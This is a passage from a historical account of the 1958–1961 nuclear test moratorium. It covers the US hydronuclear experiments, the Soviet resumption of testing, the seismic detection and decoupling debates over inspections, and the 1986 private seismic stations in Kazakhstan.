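Still, the Soviet worry had some basis, because an ally that was free to test would have been useful to the United States if it had wanted to get round the halt. But under the wide reading, France, which wanted no halt, could end one that two other countries were keeping, and Washington had no means of stopping the French programme.

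The Soviet Union did not resume testing until more than 18 months after the first French test. It treated the French tests as something that could release it from its promise if it chose. If a government can keep such a release in reserve indefinitely, its rival cannot know whether the promise is still in force.

### Experiments that Washington did not count as tests

In January 1960, less than two weeks after its formal promise expired, the United States began a series of secret experiments with nuclear weapon parts. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives the fullest account.

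The experiments arose from a safety problem. In a nuclear weapon, chemical explosive squeezes the fissile material until a chain reaction starts. Most early bombs stored the two at least partly apart, so that an accident could not set off a nuclear explosion. The compact designs that the United States first tested in 1955 made this difficult and sometimes impossible. Designers therefore needed to know that a weapon had one-point safety, meaning that if a fire or a crash set off the explosive at any single point, there would be no appreciable nuclear yield. Their computers could not predict this reliably, so they used safety tests, in which an unsafe design could release energy equivalent to tons of explosive.

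The autumn 1958 test series in Nevada was mostly about this problem, and some of the results were puzzling. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that safety seemed to depend critically on which point went off first. This raised doubts about four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The armed forces restricted how crews handled the weapons, and production of some stopped. Redesigning them seemed to require nuclear tests, which the halt ruled out.

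On 26 August 1959, the same day that the United States publicly extended its testing halt, Los Alamos proposed getting round it with hydronuclear experiments. Designers would fire a weapon's explosive assembly with too little fissile material for any chain reaction. They would add slightly more material in each later experiment until their instruments detected a chain reaction just beginning to multiply, and would stop before the energy release reached an agreed limit. From the results they could work out how the full weapon would behave.

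Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wrote that his staff had to be confident that their work was "honest and consistent with established national policy", and that the president understood it. Eisenhower decided in September to go ahead without an announcement, though officials were to have one ready in case they needed it. On 18 December McCone assured him that no experiment would release more energy than one pound of high explosive. A message dated 31 December, the last day of the formal American halt, told Bradbury that the president had approved the series and that an experiment of this type was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium's terms.

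Los Alamos fired the first experiment on 12 January 1960 and conducted 35 in total, underground at its own remote site. Livermore conducted a smaller number in Nevada. Up to April 1960, the largest nuclear release at Los Alamos was about a thousandth of a pound. The largest in the entire Los Alamos series, in June 1961, was four-tenths of a pound, roughly a thousandth of the yield of the last American test before the halt.

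The legal argument depended on the definition of a nuclear explosion, and nobody had agreed on one. Thorn and Westervelt say that the government had no policy on such experiments when the halt began. They suggest that a nuclear explosion should mean a release of energy, per gram of material, at least comparable to that of chemical explosive. By that measure, none of the experiments was an explosion. Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of testing, later agreed that they were not bomb tests, although he wrongly thought they had produced no nuclear yield at all. However, the United States had counted its earlier one-point safety shots as nuclear tests, even though a successful one also produced almost no nuclear yield. The new experiments differed in that they started with amounts of material too small to explode and took place during a halt.

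Most of the programme was plainly about safety, as Thorn and Westervelt present it, but some experiments gathered data on how fissile materials behave under pressure, which designers also need for new weapons. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, think the June 1961 experiment probably involved the W-54, a small battlefield warhead that had just entered production, and that its purpose was to reassure the military about the yield. They infer this from the experiment's date and description, since the weapon's identity is still secret. If they are right, the United States used the exemption for at least one weapon it was developing during the halt.

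George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, mentioned the experiments in a 1976 memoir, but few people noticed. The experiments became more widely known on 28 February 1987, when Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that Eisenhower had approved them. McDonnell, who cites Gordon's article, judges that they at least violated the spirit of the moratorium.

Whether the American experiments broke the letter of the promise depends more on their dates than on their yields. By 12 January 1960 the United States was no longer promising not to test, so even a full-sized explosion would have broken only the promise to give notice. Eisenhower had publicly mentioned "laboratory-type experimentation" two weeks earlier. A Soviet reader would not have guessed from this phrase that the experiments involved plutonium and high explosive, so if they counted as tests, the notice was poor.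 According to a Russian weapons expert whom Cochran and Paine do not name, the Soviet Union carried out several dozen similar experiments, with yields below 100 kg of TNT. Their dates were still undisclosed in 1995, so it is unclear whether any of them fell within the halt.

### Was the Soviet Union still bound in August 1961?

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. Americans have usually called this a violation. Thorn and Westervelt call it a "surprise abrogation".

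The case for breach starts from the Soviet pledge of August 1959, which had no expiry date and only one condition, that the Western powers not test. Neither the United States nor Britain had exploded a nuclear weapon since. Eisenhower had declared himself free to test, but the pledge depended on what the West did. Moscow's announcement of 30 August, two days before it resumed testing, did not release it from the pledge. It had never reserved a right to withdraw on notice, and a pledge it could cancel so late would have given the West little assurance.

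Those who think the Soviet promise had lapsed can point to the French tests, which ended it if France counted as one of the Western powers. They can also point to the hydronuclear experiments. If these were tests, the Soviet condition had failed on 12 January 1960, but Moscow did not know this and so can hardly have acted on it. A third argument is that the pledge was only a statement of policy, for which the Soviet Union got no lasting promise in return. On this view, a government may change its policy when it likes, especially once its rival has stopped offering the same restraint. Strictly, that would make August 1961 a withdrawal rather than a lapse, since no term or condition had run out.

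The case for a breach looks stronger, mainly because the narrow reading of "Western powers" is the natural one and the French tests are the only serious ground for saying the promise had lapsed. But for 20 months the United States had declined to make the same promise in return. Kennedy complained instead that the Soviet Union had prepared to test "while we were at the table negotiating", in words Foster quotes in Ogle. None of the declarations forbade preparation. He was accusing the Soviet Union of bad faith in the talks, and it could have been guilty of that even if its promise had lapsed.

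The United States could have announced on 30 August that it would test on 1 September without breaking its word, because its last declaration required at most two days' notice. Some American officials were ready to give less. McDonnell quotes a June 1961 message between the State Department and the embassy in Moscow suggesting that, if the United States resumed testing, it should neither admit nor deny its tests and should "stick completely to the 'no comment' position". That would have broken Eisenhower's promise of notice, unless Kennedy thought the promise had ended with Eisenhower's term. The question never came up, because Kennedy announced the American resumption on 5 September, ten days before the first test.

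## Whether a hidden test could be detected

To rely on the first halt, each government had to be able to tell whether its rival had tested. It could be fairly confident of detecting most kinds of explosion. The experts who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal a test in the air, and that sound waves in the water would reveal one at sea. Underground tests were much harder to identify, because if an explosion is deep enough to keep its debris in the ground, a distant observer can detect only the shaking, which can be hard to distinguish from an earthquake.

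### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The first signal to reach a distant station is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists work out where it started by comparing its arrival times at several stations. They must first decide which signals at the different stations came from the same event, which is difficult because about ten earthquakes a day send out waves as large as those from Rainier, the 1.7 kt tunnel test of 1957.

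The Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected the Rainier test. When scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the same recording contains many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so nobody who didn't already know about the test would have picked it out.

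In 1958 the only accepted way to identify an explosion was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first rise at every seismic station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground first rises at some stations and falls at others. One clear downward first movement would therefore rule out an explosion. But the P-wave, the first seismic wave to arrive, often emerges from the background noise so gradually that the direction of the first movement is unclear.

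In the early 1960s, too late for the first halt, seismologists found a better method: comparing an event's P-waves with its surface waves, which travel along the ground. When an earthquake and an explosion have P-waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Richards and Zavales cite a 1983 study by Lynn Sykes and others, in which 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above could be identified as earthquakes from their depth or position at sea alone. Surface waves were enough to identify the rest.

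### Magnitude, yield and the big hole

Seismologists relate the magnitude of an underground explosion, m, to its yield with a formula:

m = a + b log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Both vary from place to place. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada. Both sets apply to explosives packed tightly into hard rock below the water table.

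A 5 kt test at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 5.0 (4.45 + 0.75 × log 5, where log 5 is 0.70). The same test in Nevada would have a magnitude of about 4.5, largely because the rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves' energy.

If the testers fire the same device in an underground cavity so large that the blast is too weak to deform the rock permanently when it reaches the walls, much less of the energy goes into seismic waves. This is called decoupling. Each unit of magnitude stands for a tenfold difference in wave size, so a cavity that makes the waves 70 times smaller lowers the magnitude by 1.85, the base-10 logarithm of 70. The Semipalatinsk test would drop from 5.0 to 3.1, about the same as a packed explosion of 17 tons. This agrees with Khalturin and colleagues, who put a fully decoupled test of around 5 kt between magnitude 3 and 3.5.

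| A 5 kt test | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Packed in hard rock | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Waves 10 times smaller | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Waves 70 times smaller | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Waves 300 times smaller | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Officials sometimes divided an explosion's yield, rather than the size of its seismic waves, by the decoupling factor, which assumes that decoupling has a weaker effect. With a factor of 70, they would treat a five-kiloton explosion as one of 71 tons, which would have a magnitude of 3.6 at Semipalatinsk.

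### The Geneva experts and the 5 kt estimate

In the spring of 1958 Hans Bethe's panel in Washington judged that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground tests down to 1 or 2 kt. The panel had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test. The Conference of Experts, which brought Western and Soviet-bloc scientists together in Geneva on 1 July, also had data only from Rainier.

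The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. The Western scientists objected that a government running its own station could switch a few wires and make an upward movement look like a downward one. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations, which was more than the Soviet delegation would consider.

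Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10%. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these unidentified events a year, and American experts about 100.

The experts recommended a system based on Penney's plan and finished on 21 August, the day before Eisenhower announced his offer to stop testing. They had not agreed on who would decide when to inspect. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The 5 kt figure was also less reliable than it seemed, because it described a network that did not exist and, as TIME noted, was based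 on a single test.

### How confidence fell

American seismologists got more data from HARDTACK II, the last American test series before the halt. The DTRA, a Pentagon agency, counts 37 events in the series, 18 of them safety experiments. Eight of the explosions were underground, but only two, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), produced signals good enough for judging the Geneva network.

The seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, because the best stations near it had recorded unusually strong signals. Even this small change mattered. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if an explosion of a given yield produces a weaker signal than expected, many more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. By the American count of the time, the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above 4.0. The new data also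 suggested that the first movement of the ground had to be three times as large as the background noise to be read reliably, not twice as large, as the experts had assumed.

James Killian passed the preliminary findings to Donald Quarles at the Pentagon on 9 December 1958. On 5 January 1959 the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Killian led, announced that seismographs alone would leave many more earthquakes unidentified than the experts had thought. In Geneva James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the network would meet its 90% standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. A week later John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that Moscow would see the reversal as "a breach of faith".

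Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave Congress an even more pessimistic estimate. The experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5 kt explosion. Romney put the number at 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number in those two countries was close to zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several assumptions. Romney thought there were about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when the modern figure is about 7,500. He underestimated the network's ability to detect small signals. He also used a formula that equated magnitude 4.75 with a 19 kt explosion, whereas later measurements put the yield at about 10 kt in Nevada and only 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk. Burr and Montford add that the Air Force office responsible for the earthquake count kept its work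 so secret that nobody discovered the mistake for several years.

Richards and Zavales had decades of recordings that Romney lacked, so some of this criticism is hindsight. Still, there was evidence at the time that explosions in Central Asia were easier to detect than the American estimates assumed. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan, and the Soviet delegation reported that the waves matched those of a 5 kt explosion under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, Richard's brother and a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, refused to believe it without more details. Seismologists would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5.

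Albert Latter also raised the other major doubt of 1959, that a government could hide a test by muffling it. Edward Teller had already suggested this and complained that the Geneva experts ignored deliberate cheating. Latter calculated that testing in a big enough cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Killian appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner, which reported in March that a tenfold cut in apparent yield was more likely. It recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and placing unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions. The panel thought the network could then identify 98% of 1 kt events.

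The physicist Robert Bacher told officials in July that decoupling a 10 kt explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere 124 metres across. He doubted that this was practical but had found no fault in the theory. Later that month George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as science adviser, told Eisenhower that a 100 kt explosion might look like one of half a kiloton. To have a reasonable chance of catching a series of tests below 5 kt, inspectors would have to visit every Soviet event equivalent to half a kiloton, about 1,715 a year according to the inflated earthquake count. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

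Later trials supported the theory but showed how hard it was to use. In 1960 American scientists fired chemical explosives in cavities and found that the cavities did weaken the seismic signal, though by less than a factor of 300. The United States then planned a cavity for a nuclear shot of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun to dig. A government that wanted to cheat would also have had to hide the work. These later difficulties could not reassure officials in 1959, who had a sound theory but no experience with which to judge it.

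### From doubt to deadlock

In late 1959 scientists from the three countries met again in Geneva to discuss the new data. The Soviet experts complained that the Americans had not used the seismographs specified in 1958, an objection that Richards and Zavales think irrelevant. Their other objections were stronger. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca could measure magnitude properly. The Americans had also averaged in readings from 1,000 to 2,000 km away, where a layer deep in the Earth spreads out the waves and weakens them. Including these readings lowered the estimated magnitudes of the two tests and so raised the estimated number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions of the same yield.

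Bethe and Albert Latter presented the theory of decoupling. Bethe later wrote that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a huge scale. The Russians eventually accepted the theory but said there was no proof it would work. Brown complained to John McCone that the Russians accepted American claims in private but denied them in public.

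The two sides also disagreed about what should trigger an inspection. The Soviet scientists wanted inspectors to visit only events with positive signs of an explosion, and the Western scientists replied that no such signs were known. The meeting ended with three separate statements of opinion. Eisenhower was very angry about this quarrel when he met his advisers on 29 December.

Six weeks later, Eisenhower proposed a treaty that avoided part of the problem by leaving out underground tests below magnitude 4.75. American experts trusted the network more above that level, but it would still leave some earthquakes unidentified, so the governments had to agree on how many of those sites inspectors could visit.

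In May 1959, Khrushchev had suggested fixing the number of inspections to get round the dispute over vetoes. He wrote that "no large number would be necessary", since the mere possibility of a visit would discourage cheating. Some American officials thought similarly. Christian Herter told colleagues they might have to live with an imperfect system if it gave "a reasonable level of deterrence". But McCone thought even 100 inspections a year would not be quite enough.

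In May 1960 the United States settled on inspecting 20% of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union. In July the Soviet Union offered three a year, with no veto. Suppose there are 100 suspicious events a year, and inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. A government that carries out five secret tests in a year then has about a one in three chance of escaping detection if inspectors visit 20 events, and an 86% chance if they visit three.

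The estimated number of suspicious events was too high, however. By August 1962 American seismologists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Twenty inspections would have covered all of them, and even three would have covered 20 to 30%, at least the share that Washington had asked for. Neither side knew this in 1960, and knowing it would not have removed every objection. A ban on smaller tests would have meant more suspicious events to check, and Brown thought that even a visit to the right place had only a "very small" chance of finding proof.

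The governments never agreed on the number of inspections. In the spring of 1961 Kennedy's negotiators were ready to accept as few as 12, and by the end of 1962 they were asking for eight to ten. Khrushchev, after withdrawing his offer for a time, would accept only two or three.

Soviet officials had argued from the start that inspection would help American espionage. Khrushchev later told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspections merely worked for the American and British governments, which were trying "to introduce spies into USSR". In his memoirs he gave a more specific reason, that inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was. If so, he feared honest inspectors as well as spies.

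The Americans gave Khrushchev some grounds to suspect that inspections would be used for spying. At a White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. In 1960 a Pentagon-sponsored study of the control posts included large American airfields on Soviet territory, though officials dismissed it within weeks. McDonnell recommends that inspections be intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that they become a way to gather intelligence. Given Khrushchev's fear, even the 12 visits that Kennedy's negotiators would accept probably could not have met both conditions.

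Even with better seismology, the governments would still have had to decide how much undetected testing they could tolerate. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that a network could detect tests in Nevada-type rock down to 1.5 to 3 kt. He warned that smaller tests would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design.

### Whether the Soviet Union tested in secret

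In the spring of 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked whether the Soviet Union was already cheating. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, could not say, and told him it would be a "matter of luck" whether his agencies detected a small test. The intelligence agencies considered the same question in an estimate dated 25 April, "Possibility of Soviet Nuclear Testing During the Moratorium". In September the CIA (1961) cited it as the agencies' latest judgement of how likely secret testing was.

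Officials still treated the question as open. In July a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky did not know whether the Soviet Union was testing secretly. In September, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (State Department, Office of the Historian, 1961) discussed what purpose the new Soviet tests would serve "if" there had already been secret ones.

The official Russian list shows no test during the halt. Richards and Zavales date the first Soviet underground nuclear explosion to 11 October 1961, six weeks after the halt ended. Before that, as Khalturin and colleagues describe, Soviet engineers had practised with chemical explosives, firing 190 tons on the last day of 1959, the 660 tons in March 1960 and another 600 tons at Semipalatinsk in June 1961, partly to learn how to contain an underground explosion. These shots broke no promise, and they make it less likely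 that the Soviet Union secretly tested nuclear weapons underground during the halt, because engineers who had already done so would have had less need to practise. Tiny experiments like the American hydronuclear ones remain possible, since no seismic network could have detected them.

Six stations in a new American network and one in Sweden recorded the October 1961 test. Its magnitude was about 4.8, which suggests a yield of about 3 kt. It was apparently identified as nuclear, but few people knew of it. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced a much larger Soviet underground test in February 1962, most reports called it the country's first.

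Gnome, a 3 kt American test in New Mexico in December 1961, gave less encouraging results. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded the explosion, but their data placed it about 130 km underground, when its actual depth was about 350 metres. Under the Soviet criteria it would have counted as an earthquake. Seismologists could correct such errors once they knew how fast seismic waves travelled through a region, but a cheater might choose a region where nobody had measured those speeds.

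By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales think the network would have been about ten times better than that and could have monitored explosions down to magnitude 3. That is close to the magnitude of 3.1 calculated above for a decoupled 5 kt test at Semipalatinsk.

### The stations of 1986

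During the second halt, a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. The governments had failed to agree on such stations in 1960. Researchers from three American universities opened the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). Thomas Cochran of the Council hoped to show that it was possible to set up stations for monitoring a test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

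The team first used portable instruments to measure background noise and choose sites. By early November it had built three permanent stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. Each stood on granite and had a borehole 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less noise from the surface. The team planned to put one seismometer in each borehole and others in a vault above it, recording 250 readings a second. Soviet staff were to run the stations day and night, with American scientists based at Karkaralinsk. Three matching stations in California and Nevada were due to open in the spring of 1987.

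The location was as useful as the equipment. The US Geological Survey noted that the rock at the sites closely resembled that of Degelen mountain, part of the Soviet test site. According to an American research grant reproduced on Grantome, earlier recordings from comparable distances had come only from Iran, Afghanistan and India. The waves reaching those countries had crossed zones of active faults and mountain-building, which made it harder to judge what they had been like at the source.

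On 21 July 1986 the Karkaralinsk station recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 km away. The signal was clear up to at least 30 cycles a second, the limit of the equipment. Distant stations mostly record P-waves at 0.5 to 5 cycles a second. Clear high frequencies gave seismologists more information about small explosions. Charles Archambeau, who chaired the project's American science committee, had just co-written a paper on using such signals to detect tests muffled by decoupling.

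The stations could also help settle an argument about the size of Soviet tests. By the formulas above, a 150 kt explosion at Semipalatinsk, the largest the Threshold Test Ban allowed, has a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone who assumed the rock was like Nevada's would estimate the yield at about 470 kt and accuse Moscow of a gross violation. Other seismologists had already argued that waves lost less energy under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, but they had inferred this from indirect measurements.

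In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists jointly set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. Two 9-ton explosions had magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, almost exactly the magnitude calculated above for a 5 kt test decoupled by a factor of 70. The scientists knew when and where to look, but a monitor would have to pick out such a signal among those from mines and quarries. Khalturin and colleagues later found that this was easier than many had feared. Miners usually set off their charges in rapid sequence, which produces such weak waves that stations detect only about a hundredth as many blasts as the amounts of explosive would suggest.

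The stations did not show that the United States could police a halt across the whole Soviet Union. They were close to the main declared test site, where a government would be least likely to cheat, and a full system would have needed many more stations. The Soviet halt was still in force for their first seven months, so they had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record during that time. The agreement that allowed them was between a private group and an academy, and it gave the American government no right to inspect anything. The two governments first measured explosions at each other's test sites in their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

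## How the first halt ended in 1961

By August 1961 the American and Soviet governments were both planning to test again, and neither had told the other. Khrushchev had told his weapon designers on 10 July that they would test that autumn. On 27 July Kennedy decided to prepare for tests in 1962 or later. The Soviet Union then ended the halt.

### The pressure on Kennedy

Two days after Kennedy's election, Robert Wilson, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called in a speech for an early return to underground testing. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, urged Kennedy to resume testing if another 60 days of talks produced no agreement. The pressure then grew, according to Ogle. The Chiefs wanted tests in the atmosphere, the Defense Department wanted only underground ones, and the State Department wanted to put off the decision. Edward Teller said publicly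 that the Soviet Union had been testing underground since the halt began. In June Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, appealed to Kennedy to announce new tests within a few weeks. In a Gallup poll in July, respondents favored resuming tests by more than two to one, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

None of these people had evidence that the Soviet Union was cheating. The intelligence estimate of April 1961 concluded that the Soviets had probably not tested, because exposure would have done them too much political damage. In May, Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told his boss, McGeorge Bundy, that the military case for testing depended on the "growing risk of Soviet clandestine testing" (quoted in McDonnell) if the Americans went on refraining, not on how much the United States would gain from tests. On this argument, a halt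 that nobody can check becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, even if nobody breaks it.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued more directly the same month that new tests would make the American stockpile cheaper and more effective. But Wolfgang Panofsky's panel of scientists reported in the summer that there was no urgent need to test and that the United States would keep some of its technical lead for a time without testing. The panel left the decision to political and military judgement, and the Joint Chiefs attacked its report.

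The talks in Geneva gave Kennedy little help in resisting this pressure. When they resumed on 21 March, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, withdrew his government's agreement to a single administrator for the control organisation. He proposed three, one from each side and one neutral, who would have to agree on all major decisions. The Americans called this the "Troika" and regarded it as a veto.

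Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June. They talked mainly about Berlin. Khrushchev again threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. On testing, Khrushchev would drop the Troika only if the test ban became part of talks on complete disarmament. Kennedy answered that this would prolong the uninspected halt for years.

Back in Washington on 6 June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was "how to disengage from these negotiations" so that the Soviet Union would seem to be at fault. A message of 8 June between the State Department and the embassy in Moscow proposed that the West immediately offer to ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, so that Moscow would take the blame if it refused and later tested in the atmosphere. On 17 June the United States formally warned the Soviet Union that it could not suspend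 its tests indefinitely without being certain that Moscow had stopped too. Three days later Kennedy recalled his chief negotiator, Arthur Dean, from Geneva.

Kennedy still hesitated because he worried about world opinion, and especially about the United Nations. In his decision of 27 July, which Burr and Montford reproduce, he chose to try diplomacy once more and take the American case to the General Assembly, while preparing for tests "not earlier than 1962". The next day McNamara wrote to John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, recommending that preparations begin and warning of "grave consequences" if only the Soviet Union tested. In early August Kennedy told the National Security Council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon".

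### The decision in Moscow

At a rally in Moscow on 21 June, Khrushchev promised only that the Soviet Union would test again as soon as the United States did. On 10 July he summoned scientists from Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, to the Kremlin. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes the meeting using the memoirs of Soviet weapons scientists. Khrushchev told them he planned to resume testing in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, replied that further tests were unnecessary.

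Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he also sent Khrushchev a note that day. A bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994) quotes the note's warning that new tests would "seriously jeopardize the test ban negotiations". Khrushchev, furious, told Sakharov to leave politics to people who understood it, and said that he himself would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov then went back to work and, by his own account, did all he could to get the most out of the test series.

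At the end of July Khrushchev gave McCloy a different story. He said that his scientists were pressing him to test, that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure, and that he had so far put off the decision. He may have meant that he could still cancel the series, but his designers had already been at work for about three weeks. In August he called the scientists to another secret meeting, where officers carried in a wooden model of the largest bomb. Late that month Dean was back in Geneva, presenting new American proposals.

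Khrushchev must have decided by 10 July, and preparation may have begun earlier. On 12 June Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that the United States would find it extremely difficult to get ready for tests before 1 August, 50 days away. The Soviet Union held its first test 53 days after the Kremlin meeting of 10 July, and the series that followed was much larger than any before. Its engineers either worked far faster than the Americans could, had kept their test sites in good order during the halt, or had started preparing before the meeting. In his foreword to Ogle's history, John Foster sees signs of "careful and deliberate preparation" in the series. But a government can keep its test sites ready without having decided to use them.

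The project to build the largest bomb, at least, started only after the July meeting, although some of the designers had worked out the idea after reading foreign press reports about giant bombs in May 1960. The team built it in under four months by reusing the casing of a giant bomb that the Soviet government had abandoned in the 1950s, and a more efficient design principle that it had tested in February 1958. Sakharov was still making changes a few days before the explosion.

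### From the announcement to the first American test

In its statement of 30 August, the Soviet Union blamed the United States, accusing it of being about to test underground. It also claimed that Soviet scientists had designs for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 Mt. American acoustic sensors picked up the first test on 1 September almost at once. Analysts had no other data yet and guessed that the yield was about 150 kt.

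Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, responded on 3 September by offering to ban tests in the atmosphere. Each country would rely on its own monitoring, so the Soviet Union would not have to admit inspectors. The offer resembled the one in the June message, and it would have restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States. The Soviet Union had just begun a series of atmospheric tests and had never tested underground, where the United States would still be free to test.

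Kennedy did not wait for an answer. On 5 September he discussed underground tests with Seaborg and said he wanted the first American explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, to avoid unfavourable comment about American power. Seaborg told him that the Commission could not arrange a large test before 15 September. When Kennedy learned of the third Soviet test, he ordered testing to resume, but only underground and in laboratories, without fallout. He later asked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, "What choice did we have?" and said that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

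Khrushchev formally rejected the atmospheric ban on 9 September. The United States tested on 15 September, as planned. Kennedy had wanted the explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, but it yielded only 2.6 kt.

### Why the American response was slow

The response lag is the time one side needs to detect that the other has resumed testing and then to respond effectively. In 1961 detection took almost no time, because the Soviet Union had announced its tests and American sensors would have detected explosions in the atmosphere anyway. But the United States still took two weeks to set off one small bomb and almost eight months to begin testing in the atmosphere.

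Much of this delay came from low readiness. After the tests of 1958, the United States had dismantled most of what it needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. An effort in late 1959 to make the Nevada site ready to test within 90 days had shifted by mid-1960 towards research on detecting underground explosions. Joint Task Force 7, the military organisation that had run the Pacific tests, also came to an end.

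Officials who wanted to rebuild this capacity in the summer of 1961 had to consider how the preparations would look. In June the Atomic Energy Commission planned on the assumption that Kennedy would announce them, while the Pentagon assumed that he would say nothing. On 27 July Kennedy set 1962 as the earliest date for American tests. The Soviet Union tested five weeks later, at least four months before the United States had planned to be ready.

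Testing in the atmosphere required much more work, because the United States had to assemble a new task force and obtain the use of Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific. By mid-October Kennedy had authorised preparations without committing himself to the tests. Seaborg advised him to approve them before the Soviet series ended, because protests might be much more severe later. Kennedy waited, and the American series began on 25 April 1962, 236 days after the first Soviet test.

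Kennedy's political caution accounts for some of those eight months, so the whole period does not measure readiness. The first two weeks are better evidence, because on 5 September he wanted a large underground explosion as soon as possible and his laboratories could not provide one. Foster, writing in September 1985 during Gorbachev's halt, called the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". He clearly meant this as a warning against joining another halt, but the events of September 1961 support his description.

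### What each side learned from its tests

Western monitors knew at once that the Soviet series had begun, but they had trouble counting the tests and measuring their yields. As late as 1985, Foster counted 45 tests in 65 days and put the largest at 63 Mt. The official Russian list has 59 tests in the same period, and the largest yielded 50 Mt. The American government may have detected some of the missing tests without making them public.

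American officials who met on 14 September to discuss Soviet motives thought the Soviet Union wanted to develop smaller weapons, warheads for shooting down missiles, and a trigger for a very large bomb. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, believed it wanted more sophisticated warheads that would produce the same effect with less nuclear material. If they were right, the Soviet Union was mostly doing ordinary design work that had accumulated over nearly three years.

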